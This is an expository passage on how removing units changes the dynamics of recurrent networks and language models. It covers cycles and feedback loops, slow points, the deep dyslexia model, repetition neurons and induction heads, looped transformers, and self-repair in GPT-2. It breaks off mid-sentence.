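Hwang and colleagues measured how weight symmetry affects cycles in random networks whose units all update at once. Their scale runs from 1 for symmetric weights, where wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, through 0, where the two weights between a pair of units are unrelated, to −1 for antisymmetric weights, where wᵢⱼ = −wⱼᵢ. Above about 0.5, the networks mostly have fixed points and two-step cycles. Below that value, the typical cycle length grows exponentially with the number of units, except at −1, where every cycle has exactly four steps.

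### A cycle that one unit was preventing

A network of three units shows how a removal can start a cycle. All units update simultaneously, the prime marks a unit's next value, and step(z) is 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise:

x′ = step(2h − y + 0.5)
y′ = step(x − 0.5)
h′ = step(h − 0.5)

Unit h keeps its value and excites x. Unit x excites y, and y inhibits x. If h is on, the input to x is 2.5 − y, which is positive whether y is on or off. So x stays on and keeps y on. If h is removed, the input to x becomes 0.5 − y, and x turns on only when y is off. The table gives the values of x and y at each step.

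| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h on | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| h removed | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| h and y removed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Without h, the network repeats a four-step cycle: x turns y on, y turns x off, y loses its input and turns off, and x comes back on. Removing y as well breaks the cycle, and x stays on.

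The damage depends on when the researcher measures it. If the network's job is to keep x on, removing h seems to cause complete failure at step 2 and no harm at step 4. A researcher who recorded only every fourth step would conclude that the network had settled. Averaged over the cycle, the damage is 0.5. Removing y alone does no damage, and neither does removing both, so the interaction between h and y is 0 − 0.5 − 0 = −0.5. As with the two connections in the Space Invaders network, the second removal undoes the harm from the first.

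The cycle comes from negative feedback between x and y. Before the damage, h overrode this feedback by sending x more excitation than y could cancel. The signal from h is constant, so h does not control the network's timing. The intact network has the same cycle if it starts with h off, because h then stays off. Running the intact network from many starting states can therefore reveal whether a cycle existed before the damage.

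Down-weighting shows how much of h's signal the network needs. If a factor w scales the message from h to x while h is on, then

x′ = step(2w − y + 0.5)

When y is on, x stays on only if 2w − 0.5 is above zero. At w = 0.3, x stays on and the network's behavior doesn't visibly change. Once w falls to 0.25, the input to x is exactly zero, so x turns off and the cycle begins. The value used to replace h matters for the same reason. If h is on in half of a researcher's test runs, mean ablation replaces it with 0.5, which is enough to keep x on. The researcher might then conclude that h is dispensable, even though replacing it with zero starts the cycle.

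### Positive and negative loops

A *feedback loop* is a closed path of influence. It is negative if it contains an odd number of inhibiting links, and positive otherwise. The loop between x and y is negative because it has one inhibiting link, from y to x. Unit h's connection to itself is a positive loop.

The biologist René Thomas, who studied networks of genes that switch each other on and off, proposed two rules about such loops:

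1. A network can have more than one stable state only if it contains a positive loop.
2. A network can keep oscillating only if it contains a negative loop.

*Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (Richard, 2009) proves the second rule for networks that update one unit at a time. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network* (Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas, 2020) states the first rule as a theorem for on-off networks, which have at most one fixed point if they have no positive loop. It also cites François Robert's theorem that an on-off network of n units with no loops has exactly one fixed point and reaches it within n steps from any starting state.

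Thomas's rules identify the loops a behaviour needs, but having those loops does not guarantee the behaviour. The intact network also contains the negative loop between x and y, yet it settles when h is on. *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (2013) gives a stronger result for networks in which every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediates. Such a network has no fixed point if it has no positive loop, and at least two if it has no negative loop. Once h is removed, x and y form a network of this kind with no positive loop, so the signs of their two connections are enough to predict that they cannot settle. The theorem does not apply to the intact network, because neither x nor y can influence h.

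Aracena and colleagues prove that an on-off network of n units with no positive loops either reaches its only fixed point within n simultaneous updates or has no fixed point. To find out whether a damaged network of this kind can settle, it is therefore enough to run n + 1 updates from any state and check whether the last two states match. For x and y, starting with both off, the second update gives 1, 1 and the third gives 0, 1, so the pair has no fixed point.

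A connection may have an effect in some states and none in others, so finding the loops requires testing more than one state. With h on, switching y makes no difference to x, so a researcher who tested only that state would miss the inhibiting link. A network can sustain an oscillation even if no single state has a whole negative loop active at once. *A circuit-preserving mapping from multilevel to Boolean dynamics* (2017) describes examples, including one made of on-off units, although researchers once suspected that such a state was always necessary. The rule that sustained oscillation requires a negative loop holds only for the full diagram of influences, with links collected from all states.

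### A false alarm from simultaneous updates

Two units that copy each other can alternate for ever without any negative feedback:

a′ = step(b − 0.5)
b′ = step(a − 0.5)

If a is on and b is off, they swap values at every step. Their loop is positive, since neither inhibits the other. They alternate only because they update at the same time, so each copies the value the other had before the step. If a updates first, both end up off, and if b updates first, both end up on.

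For this pair, Hopfield's energy is E = −ab + 0.5a + 0.5b, which is 0.5 when the units differ and 0 when they agree. Updating either unit alone would lower the energy to 0, but updating both at once leaves it at 0.5.

The control is therefore to repeat the run while updating one randomly chosen unit at a time. Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2023), in *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks*, use this method because it removes oscillations that depend on simultaneous updates and preserves the fixed points. The cycle of x and y persists under this control because, in each of its four states, exactly one of the two units would change if updated, so the pair goes through the same states in the same order. Each round takes eight random updates on average, since half of them change nothing. If the real network updates its units simultaneously,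 the alternation of a and b is still part of its behaviour, but it is not evidence of negative feedback.

Cycles that depend on simultaneous updates can also be long. Suppose ten units form three one-way rings of two, three and five units, and each unit copies the one before it. A pattern travelling round each ring returns after two, three or five steps, so the whole network can take 30 steps to repeat. Removing one unit from the ring of five silences the rest of that ring and shortens the cycle to six steps. Kumar and colleagues use rings of many lengths to build networks with extremely long cycles. They put a block of neurons at each position, and each neuron follows the majority of the preceding block, so the rings recover from many random errors. They prove this only for simultaneous updates.

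### Breaking every loop

A *feedback vertex set* is a group of units that includes at least one unit from every loop. Removing the whole group leaves a network without loops, which by Robert's theorem must settle on a single state within n steps. In the three-unit example, h and y form such a set, and so do h and x. Removing h alone leaves the loop between x and y intact.

Finding the smallest feedback vertex set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. In a ten-unit network, a researcher can check all 1,024 groups of units. If the network still cycles after a group is removed, at least one loop remains. But a network that settles can also contain a loop, as the intact network does when h is on.

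Aracena and colleagues explain that a network has at most 2ᵖ fixed points, where p is the smallest number of units that together touch every positive loop. In the example, h alone touches every positive loop, so the network can have at most two fixed points, and it has one. Deleting a unit can destroy loops but not add any, so it cannot raise this limit. Damage can therefore increase the number of fixed points only if the intact network had fewer than its limit.

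Controlling the same sets can steer a network. Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, build on a proof that forcing the units of a feedback vertex set to behave as they do in one of the network's long-term patterns brings all the other units into that pattern. Their method also fixes any units that receive no input. It works for a broad class of networks and requires only the wiring diagram, not the strength of each connection. In the biological networks they examined, it required controlling between 1% and 18% of the units, compared with more than 21% in the social networks.

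Forcing the whole set is sufficient but often unnecessary. In *Structure-based approach to identifying small sets of driver nodes in biological networks*, Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2021) describe a simplified signalling network from a form of leukaemia with two fixed points, one for cell death and one for survival of the diseased cell. Two molecules, S1P and FLIP, form a feedback vertex set. Holding S1P off leads to cell death from every starting state, and holding it on leads to survival. Holding FLIP either on or off leaves both outcomes possible. A researcher therefore has to test each member of the set, because membership alone does not make a unit important.

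### The eigenvalue test

A network can also have a fixed point that it never stays at, because the slightest disturbance drives it away. For networks with continuous activations, the *Jacobian* J shows whether a fixed point is unstable in this way. J is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on the next value of every unit, so a small deviation d from the fixed point becomes Jd after one update. An *eigenvalue* of J is the number λ by which one update multiplies a deviation in certain directions. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, deviations shrink and the fixed point is stable. If any is larger than 1 in size, some deviations grow.

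The step function has no useful derivative, so the three-unit example needs a smooth version. Let X and Y run from −1 (off) to 1 (on), and let w again be the strength of the message from h:

X′ = tanh(g(4w − Y))
Y′ = tanh(gX)

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, and g sets how steep it is. As g grows, the units behave more like the on-off units above.

Without h, w is 0 and the network has a fixed point at X = Y = 0. In the Jacobian there, the entry for Y's effect on X is −g, the entry for X's effect on Y is g, and the others are 0. Its eigenvalues are ±gi, where i is the square root of −1. With g = 2 their size is 2, so a small deviation doubles at each update. The factor i also rotates the deviation by a quarter turn in the plane of X and Y, so it points in its original direction again after four updates. The eigenvalues correctly predict both the instability and the four-step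 cycle.

With h at full strength, X is so close to its maximum that Y can hardly affect it. The fixed point moves to about X = 1, Y = 0.96, where the eigenvalues have magnitude of about 0.0025, so any small deviation vanishes almost at once. The connections between x and y have not changed, but h's signal has reduced the strength of the loop to almost nothing.

Many models of recurrent networks describe change in continuous time, as dx/dt = F(x), instead of in steps. The Jacobian then contains the derivatives of F, and a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The imaginary part gives the speed of any rotation. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak tested how reliable this calculation is in a 200-unit network they had trained to produce waves of 51 different frequencies. For each frequency, they found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the network's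 path. The imaginary parts of these points' eigenvalues closely matched the required frequencies, even though the network's activity stayed far from the points.

Unstable fixed points can also matter in a network that settles. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent values, each either +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points, of which eight were stable, one for each combination of values. Many of the unstable points had a single direction of escape, which led to one stored combination on one side and a different one on the other. When the researchers gradually strengthened an input pulse, the network came closer to one of these points and then switched to the new memory. If removing units moved such a point, the same pulse could leave the network with the wrong memory, even though every memory remained stable.

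### Slow points and drift

To find fixed points in a trained network, Sussillo and Barak start from states that the network visits during its task and search for nearby states with the smallest possible value of

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

The quantity q is half the squared speed at which the network's state changes, so it is zero at a fixed point. The search sometimes ends at a *slow point*, where q is small but not zero. The state stays near a slow point for a while and then moves away.

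Slow points can appear when damage destroys a fixed point. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, reduce the behaviour near such a point to a single equation:

dz/dt = r + z²

If r is negative, there are two fixed points, a stable one at z = −√(−r) and an unstable one at z = +√(−r). They merge when r reaches zero and no longer exist when r is positive. If r is just above zero, the state still moves slowly near z = 0, where its speed is r. A state that starts at z = 0 escapes after a time of π/(2√r), which is about 16 units for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001.

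Suppose a removal raises r from −0.0001 to 0.0001 while the network is at its stable point, z = −0.01. That point no longer exists, but z has only reached 0.002 after 100 units of time and takes about 236 units to escape. A researcher who stopped after 100 would probably report that the memory had survived. Running the network for longer helps, but a run of any fixed length will miss a slow enough drift. Measuring q gives additional evidence because it does not require waiting for the state to leave.

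A network can drift and still work well. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to give the average of the last two numbers it had received, which requires it to remember both. A perfect memory would need a continuous sheet of fixed points, one for each pair of numbers. The trained network instead had a sheet of slow points, with only two true fixed points. Its state drifted along the sheet, but too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds.

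They then damaged the network by adding small random amounts to its recurrent weights, which mainly made the remembered value drift. The sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but the network's state moved faster at all of them. The average squared error stayed below 0.01, so a test with short delays could have missed the change. The effect of the damage on performance therefore depends on how long the task requires the network to hold a value.

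### Settling on the wrong word

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a recurrent network to study *deep dyslexia*, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. Patients may read "river" as "ocean", an error of meaning, and usually also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe and extend the experiment in *Deep dyslexia*.

The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 short words, from five categories including animals and foods, into their meanings. Letters entered through 28 units, and a middle layer of 40 units passed the signal to 68 units that stood for features of meaning, such as "soft" or "found on farms". Another 60 *clean-up units* received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back. This loop gradually turned a rough first pattern in the meaning units into the exact meaning of the word.

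Each meaning thus worked as a stable fixed point with a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the network moves to it. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they produce similar first guesses, even though their meanings are far apart. The network can still read both words correctly if each guess falls into the basin of the correct meaning.

Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights, then tested all 40 words. They accepted a response only if the network's output was close to one word's meaning and clearly further from all the others, and otherwise counted an omission. The damaged network often gave the meaning of a wrong word. It could respond to "cat" with "cot", which looks similar, with "dog", which has a related meaning, or with "rat", which is similar in both ways. With one exception, every type of damage produced all three kinds of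 error more often than chance would. The comparison with chance is essential because any two words with a letter in the same position counted as visually similar, and 36% of all pairs did.

Damage to the clean-up loop can shift the boundaries between basins, so that the normal first guess for "cat" now falls into the basin of "cot". Damage nearer the letters can move the guess instead. Either way, the network settles on a complete but wrong meaning. Earlier accounts had often assumed that patients who made both visual errors and errors of meaning had injuries in several places, but in the network a single injury was enough to produce both. Its location changed only the proportions, with more visual errors after damage near the letters and more errors of meaning after damage near the meaning units. A single error of either kind is therefore weak evidence about which part has failed.

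A damaged network could keep information about a word even when it failed to give an acceptable response. When Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network gave the right word 40% of the time and otherwise gave no acceptable response, which counted as an omission. In 92% of those omissions, its state was still closest to the correct category, compared with 20% expected by chance. The network had kept most of the meaning but could no longer complete it. After the loss of 30% of the connections from the letters to the middle layer, the state was closest to the correct category in only 48% of omissions.

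One weakness of the original experiment is that a state that was still changing could count as a wrong word, because the network made only seven updates per word and the researchers matched the result to the nearest meaning. Plaut and Shallice found the same pattern of errors in a deterministic Boltzmann machine, which has symmetric weights and updates until it settles. The errors therefore do not depend on stopping early or on asymmetric weights. They also found the pattern in several other designs, provided that a clean-up process still operated after the damaged part.

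Some effects were much less robust. In the original network, damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units left 75% of the food words correct, compared with at most 34% in any other category. This advantage disappeared when Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy from different random starting weights and damaged it in the same way. The first result therefore did not show that these connections generally matter less for food words. Neuropsychologists use such selective losses, especially opposite ones known as double dissociations, to argue for separate systems.

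## Repeating text and repeated layers in language models

Language models can loop in two ways. A model can get stuck repeating one sentence, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. In *looped transformers*, a newer design, the same block of layers runs many times before the model produces a token, so the internal state can settle, cycle or drift. The tests for damaged recurrent networks apply almost directly to looped layers, but mostly by analogy to repeating text. Repetition after an ablation is weak evidence about which part has failed.

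### Why greedy text must eventually repeat

Suppose a model reads only the last T tokens and always chooses the most probable next token, a rule known as *greedy decoding*. The last T tokens then determine the next one, so they are the state of the process. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only Vᵀ possible full windows. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves from this that the text must eventually become periodic. As in a network of on-off units, a state must eventually recur, and everything after it repeats.

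This limit is far too large to matter in practice. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different windows. Since some repetition is certain, it is more useful to measure how soon it starts and how short the cycle is. The proof assumes that the model never ends its text and never chooses tokens at random. With random sampling, the same window can lead to different next tokens, so the text can leave a cycle.

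Until the text fills the context window, each new token makes the context longer, so no state can recur even if a sentence repeats many times. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a 25-token sentence has to repeat for 1,049 tokens, or about 42 rounds, before the window matches an earlier one. Until then, the model could still stop repeating the sentence.

However, the more times a model has repeated a piece of text, the less likely it is to stop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on repetition in pruned language models, gave a model a passage followed by many copies of one sentence about a cemetery. The probability of the next token in the sentence rose quickly and then levelled off near 1.

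### Repetition in undamaged models

Intact models also repeat themselves, so a damaged model's repetition rate should be compared with the intact model's. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue each one with greedy decoding. The text fell into a cycle in 82% of cases, compared with 99% for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Later models vary more. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but severe looping in reasoning models, which are trained on texts with a lot of backtracking.

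In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured the baseline in a way that resembles the small-network experiments. Zúñiga cut the context window to two tokens and ran 17 intact models with greedy decoding from 96 random token pairs. In eight of the models, at least 30% of the starts ended at a fixed point, a token that then repeats forever, and a single endpoint dominated.

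Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and learned from the same collection of texts, yet 43% of starts reached a fixed point in the first and 5% in the second, so the training text did not determine the outcome. The Pythia models usually ended on the newline character and stayed there. In two larger GPT-Neo models, more than half of the starts also led to the newline character, but the models almost always moved on from it. These counts describe only how a model continues a fragment of text, and the fixed points disappeared in four of six models when the window widened to 16 tokens.

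### Switching repetition neurons off and on

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for MLP neurons that cause repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four language models and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. A few neurons became much more active, and their activation kept rising as the repetition went on.

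They then set these neurons to zero in 100 new texts, starting at the point where each text had begun to repeat. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Silencing random neurons reduced it by less. Perplexity hardly changed, so the model was still producing coherent text. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that silencing them stops the repetition in about 30% of texts. If a second mechanism can also sustain the repetition, silencing the neurons has no effect even in texts where they were contributing.

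Conversely, adding 1 to the neurons' activations made many texts repetitive that had not been so before. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying and not just easily repeated words. But activating random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer. Repetition is therefore a common response to disturbance, so a neuron that causes it when activated is not necessarily a repetition neuron.

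### Different mechanisms behind the same text

Induction heads are the other main suspected cause of repeated text, since they promote whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) lists induction heads and repetition neurons as separate mechanisms that earlier work has proposed.

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether one mechanism could explain all repetition by making a model produce the same cycle from two kinds of prompt, either ordinary text that happened to lead into the cycle or the repeated passage itself, written out twice. After ordinary text, Pythia-1.4B gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first round. After the copied passage, the probability started much lower and rose sharply after two rounds.

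The attention heads also behaved differently under the two prompts. The researchers translated each head's output into scores for the next token and compared the token that would continue the cycle with the likeliest alternative. Two heads favoured the cycle under both prompts. A third did so only after ordinary text, when many heads each contributed a little, and a fourth only after the copied passage, when some other heads favoured the alternative. With random sampling, the model kept repeating nearly the same passage after several copied rounds, even when the randomness was high, but it tended to repeat different passages after ordinary text.

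These measurements show which tokens the heads promoted, but Mahaut and Franzon did not remove any heads, so the cycle might have continued without the ones they measured. The difference also depends on the model, since the 70-million-parameter Pythia relied heavily on the same two heads under both prompts.

### Removing induction heads

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly each behaved like an induction head on random sequences repeated four times. They then took 100 texts that had become repetitive and switched off the highest-ranked heads from the point where the repetition began.

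Removing the top 3% of heads, or 31 heads, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts, but removing larger fractions brought repetition back. Doan and colleagues infer that only a small group of heads is responsible. That explains the drop but not why repetition returned, because removing heads with no role in repetition should have left it low. Either some of the additional heads were suppressing repetition, or the wider damage itself caused repetition, as activating random neurons did. A researcher who tested only one group size could have reached the opposite conclusion about the heads' role.

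In the control groups, removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, which further complicates the result. In separate tests of pattern recognition, removing induction heads sometimes broke the output, and large models can also produce garbled text after losing a few critical neurons. Text that no longer repeats may also no longer make sense, so researchers need to measure text quality as well as repetition.

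In those pattern tests, the model received ten labelled examples and had to recognise sequences such as "XHXH". Doan and colleagues removed the 31 heads, 250 repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers, or both. Removing only the heads lowered recall by 53 to 77 points on the five tasks, and removing only the neurons lowered it by 38 to 68. Removing both lowered it by more than 90 points on three tasks. Doan and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons.

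In a strict chain, however, removing the neurons as well as the heads would cause no further loss. The larger joint loss means the neurons still received useful signals from somewhere else, perhaps the remaining heads. The interaction cannot show whether there is a cascade, because on four tasks the separate losses add up to more than 100 points, so the joint loss had to be smaller than their sum. Measuring whether the neurons' activations drop when the heads are removed would test the cascade directly.

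Removal was most selective in the middle layers, where taking out 250 repetition neurons reduced repetition but lowered recall with ten examples by at most 7 points. The repetition in those texts therefore depended partly on neurons that mattered little for the pattern tasks.

If a model starts repeating itself after an ablation, the rest of the network now favours copying under the prompts and decoding rule used. To link the repetition to the removed unit, researchers need to compare it with the intact model's repetition rate on the same prompts and with the effect of removing random units from the same layers. Even a clear difference from both does not show that the unit is part of the loop. In the three-unit network, removing h started a cycle between x and y that did not include h.

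The rules about positive and negative feedback loops do not help to locate the fault either. An ordinary transformer has no loops while computing a single token. The feedback passes through the generated text, where one token represents thousands of activations, so a researcher cannot trace a chain of exciting and inhibiting links and count their signs. Changing the decoding rule is the nearest equivalent of changing the update order in a small network. If a little random sampling stops the repetition, the repetition depended on always choosing the most probable token.

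### Layers that run many times

In a looped transformer, the feedback is inside the network. The activations from the last layer of the block go back into the first, and the weights are the same on every loop. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems and measured how far each state was from the final one.

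| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual number of loops in training | Input added in every loop | Result over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | Drifts |

The change in Ouro's state from one loop to the next also became small, but the state kept moving, like the slow drift in damaged recurrent networks.

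Even a settled model does not hold the same activations in every layer. Take a loop of two layers, B₁ and B₂, and suppose that X is a fixed point of the whole loop, so B₂(B₁(X)) = X. If Y = B₁(X), then

B₁(B₂(Y)) = B₁(X) = Y

so Y is a fixed point of the same loop when it starts at the second layer. Recorded after every layer, the state alternates between X and Y. Recorded once per loop, it stands still. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers and observed such repeating paths in the trained models. The alternation is not a sign of negative feedback, because the layers take turns applying different functions. To test for settling, a researcher has to compare the same layer across loops.

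Models can also behave differently from one token to the next. In Huginn, about 0.02% of the tokens in the mathematics problems orbited or drifted instead of settling. A long system prompt describing the model's persona raised this to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems then contained at least one such token. The researchers chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain, but testing with only one prompt can evidently miss behaviour that appears with another.

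Developers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Some keep the number of loops small and fixed, as in Ouro, while others train the model to settle so that it can run for longer. The paper describes a practical test of this difference, which keeps only the information stored in the last loop for each earlier token and uses it in all loops for later tokens. This barely changes Huginn's accuracy on mathematics problems, but Ouro's accuracy collapses at its normal four loops. Ouro's early loops evidently depend on information that its last loop no longer provides.

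### Input injection and the spectral radius

*Input injection* feeds the original input into every loop alongside the current state. Ouro lacks it, but also differs from the other models in its training and in its normalisation, which rescales the activations. To separate these causes, Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models with random weights and tried each kind of normalisation with and without injection. Every design was unstable until injection was added, and then most settled, but models with Ouro's form of normalisation stayed unstable.

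One unstable design appeared to settle when judged by a common measure, how much the direction of its state changed from loop to loop. The direction hardly changed because the state kept growing, which made each new contribution negligible by comparison. Measuring the state's size as well reveals this growth.

For models that do not normalise the state between layers, one loop has the form

x′ = Ax + Be + R(x, e)

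where x is the state, e the input, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything non-linear. The *spectral radius* ρ(A) is the size of A's largest eigenvalue. If R is left out, convergence requires

ρ(A) < 1

In one dimension, x′ = 0.5x + e approaches 2e from any starting value, while x′ = x + e grows without limit unless e is zero. Without injection, the state passes unchanged into the next loop before the layers add to it, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. Injection replaces the identity with a learned matrix. In large models, the usual random initialization gives this matrix a spectral radius below 1.

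Training did not undo this in the models Blayney and colleagues measured. Among the retrofitted models, the spectral radius was 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. They also report 0.24 for Huginn, but Huginn normalises its state in every layer, so the linear equation does not describe it, and it does not describe Ouro for the same reason.

The condition also covers only part of the update. The eigenvalue test for a damaged recurrent network uses the derivatives of the whole update, including R. For example,

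x′ = 0.5x − 3 tanh(x)

has a linear part of only 0.5, yet from almost any start it ends up alternating between about 1.9 and −1.9. A spectral radius below 1 is therefore no guarantee that a real model will settle.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number ρ replaced A. They used at most 16 loops in training and up to 128 in testing. With ρ = 0.25, the model remained stable beyond 16 loops, but with ρ = 1, its state kept growing and its perplexity rose.

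The training method also affects how well a model handles extra loops. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by over 25% when training had computed derivatives through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had used only the last two.

### Useful and useless oscillation

Oscillation in a network's state may be part of the calculation, or it may only delay the network from settling. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested this in FPRM and HRM, two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and are not language models. Near a solution, FPRM's state flips from side to side, while HRM's spirals inward.

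Park and Rusch split the distance from the solution into an oscillating part u and the remainder v:

u′ = Su
v′ = Gv + Hu

The matrix H passes the oscillation on to the rest of the state. If u shrinks by a factor r per step and v would shrink faster by itself, v eventually shrinks at rate r too. A deviation takes about ln(1000)/(−ln r) steps to shrink to a thousandth of its size, which is 66 steps for r = 0.9 and 135 for r = 0.95.

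To check this in the real models, they removed the oscillating part once, close to the solution, and let the network continue normally. It settled earlier by about as much as the equations predicted. In a wider analysis, removing the slow part's effect cut FPRM's median settling time from 218 layer runs to 162, and HRM's from 768 to 672. Late in the process, then, the oscillation mostly delays settling.

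FPRM's side-to-side oscillation seems to be useful before its answer stabilises. When Park and Rusch started halving the oscillation before that point and kept halving it, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of non-oscillating motion, as a control, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and halving the oscillation after the answer had stabilised had no effect. The evidence for the early effect is limited, because its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps the control's interval.

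A looped model's state can also settle when its answer is wrong. FPRM stops when its state has almost stopped changing, and on difficult Sudoku puzzles it stopped with a wrong solution 8.9% of the time. Park and Rusch designed another model whose state can keep rotating in directions that cannot affect its answer. It stopped on 98% of the puzzles, and its solution was wrong on only 0.1% of those. A researcher studying a damaged looped model therefore has to track the answer and the state separately.

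Otherwise, the tests for small recurrent networks apply, provided that the researcher compares the same layer across loops. Because the layers share their weights, an ordinary ablation removes the unit from every loop. Switching the unit off in a single loop would show when the model depends on it. A model that normally stops after four loops may answer correctly despite an instability that appears only after fifty, so the researcher should measure the damage both at the normal number of loops and over a longer run.

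## When other components make up for a removed one

When a unit is removed from a transformer, some later components change their output in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. It differs from redundancy, in which the surviving unit behaves as it did before. Either a surviving component contributes more, or a component that was counteracting the removed unit reduces its opposing output. Researchers disagree about which of the two happens in language models.

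### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2

The best-studied case is completing the "Mary and John" sentences, a task called *indirect object identification* because the missing name, "Mary", is the indirect object. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, solves it. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three *name-mover heads* then attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit, while a few *negative name-movers* lower it. Wang and colleagues also found eight *backup name-movers*, which contribute more when the name-movers are removed.

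A 2026 paper on conditional co-ablation, a method for finding such backups, measured the shift. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit margin between the two names, excluding its effects through later layers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
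| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the margin because the MLP blocks and the initial token representations also contribute. The name-movers directly contribute nearly all of the margin, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads rose by 1.17, so the eight documented backups account for only about half of the compensation. The rest came from the other heads, which together had lowered the margin before the removal and raised it afterward.

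Joint removals confirm that the two groups cover for each other:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each one separately, whereas for random sets of the same size the joint damage is roughly equal to the sum. The interaction between the two groups, meaning their joint damage minus the damage from removing each group alone, is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Without the eleven heads, the model still keeps about half of its margin and prefers the right name in 71% of the sentences.

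### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) soon found similar behaviour in a larger model and a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They removed whole attention or MLP layers by resampling and recorded the logit of the model's top choice. For most layers and prompts, the removal did less damage than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect at least as much because removing a layer also disturbs everything downstream.

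In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers also found that late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top choice, lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that choice is removed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

After removals in early layers, other attention layers contributed considerably to the response. But at layer 23 of 32, where a layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers whose contributions had become less negative. The paper's name fits only part of what it measured, because much of the late compensation came from weaker opposition by MLP layers rather than a new head taking over.

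Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might lead a model to develop backup components. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout might encourage self-repair but is not necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can do without it, but they did not test this.

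### Incomplete and noisy repair

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to ordinary text and removed single heads, again by resampling, in several families of models. They defined the repair as

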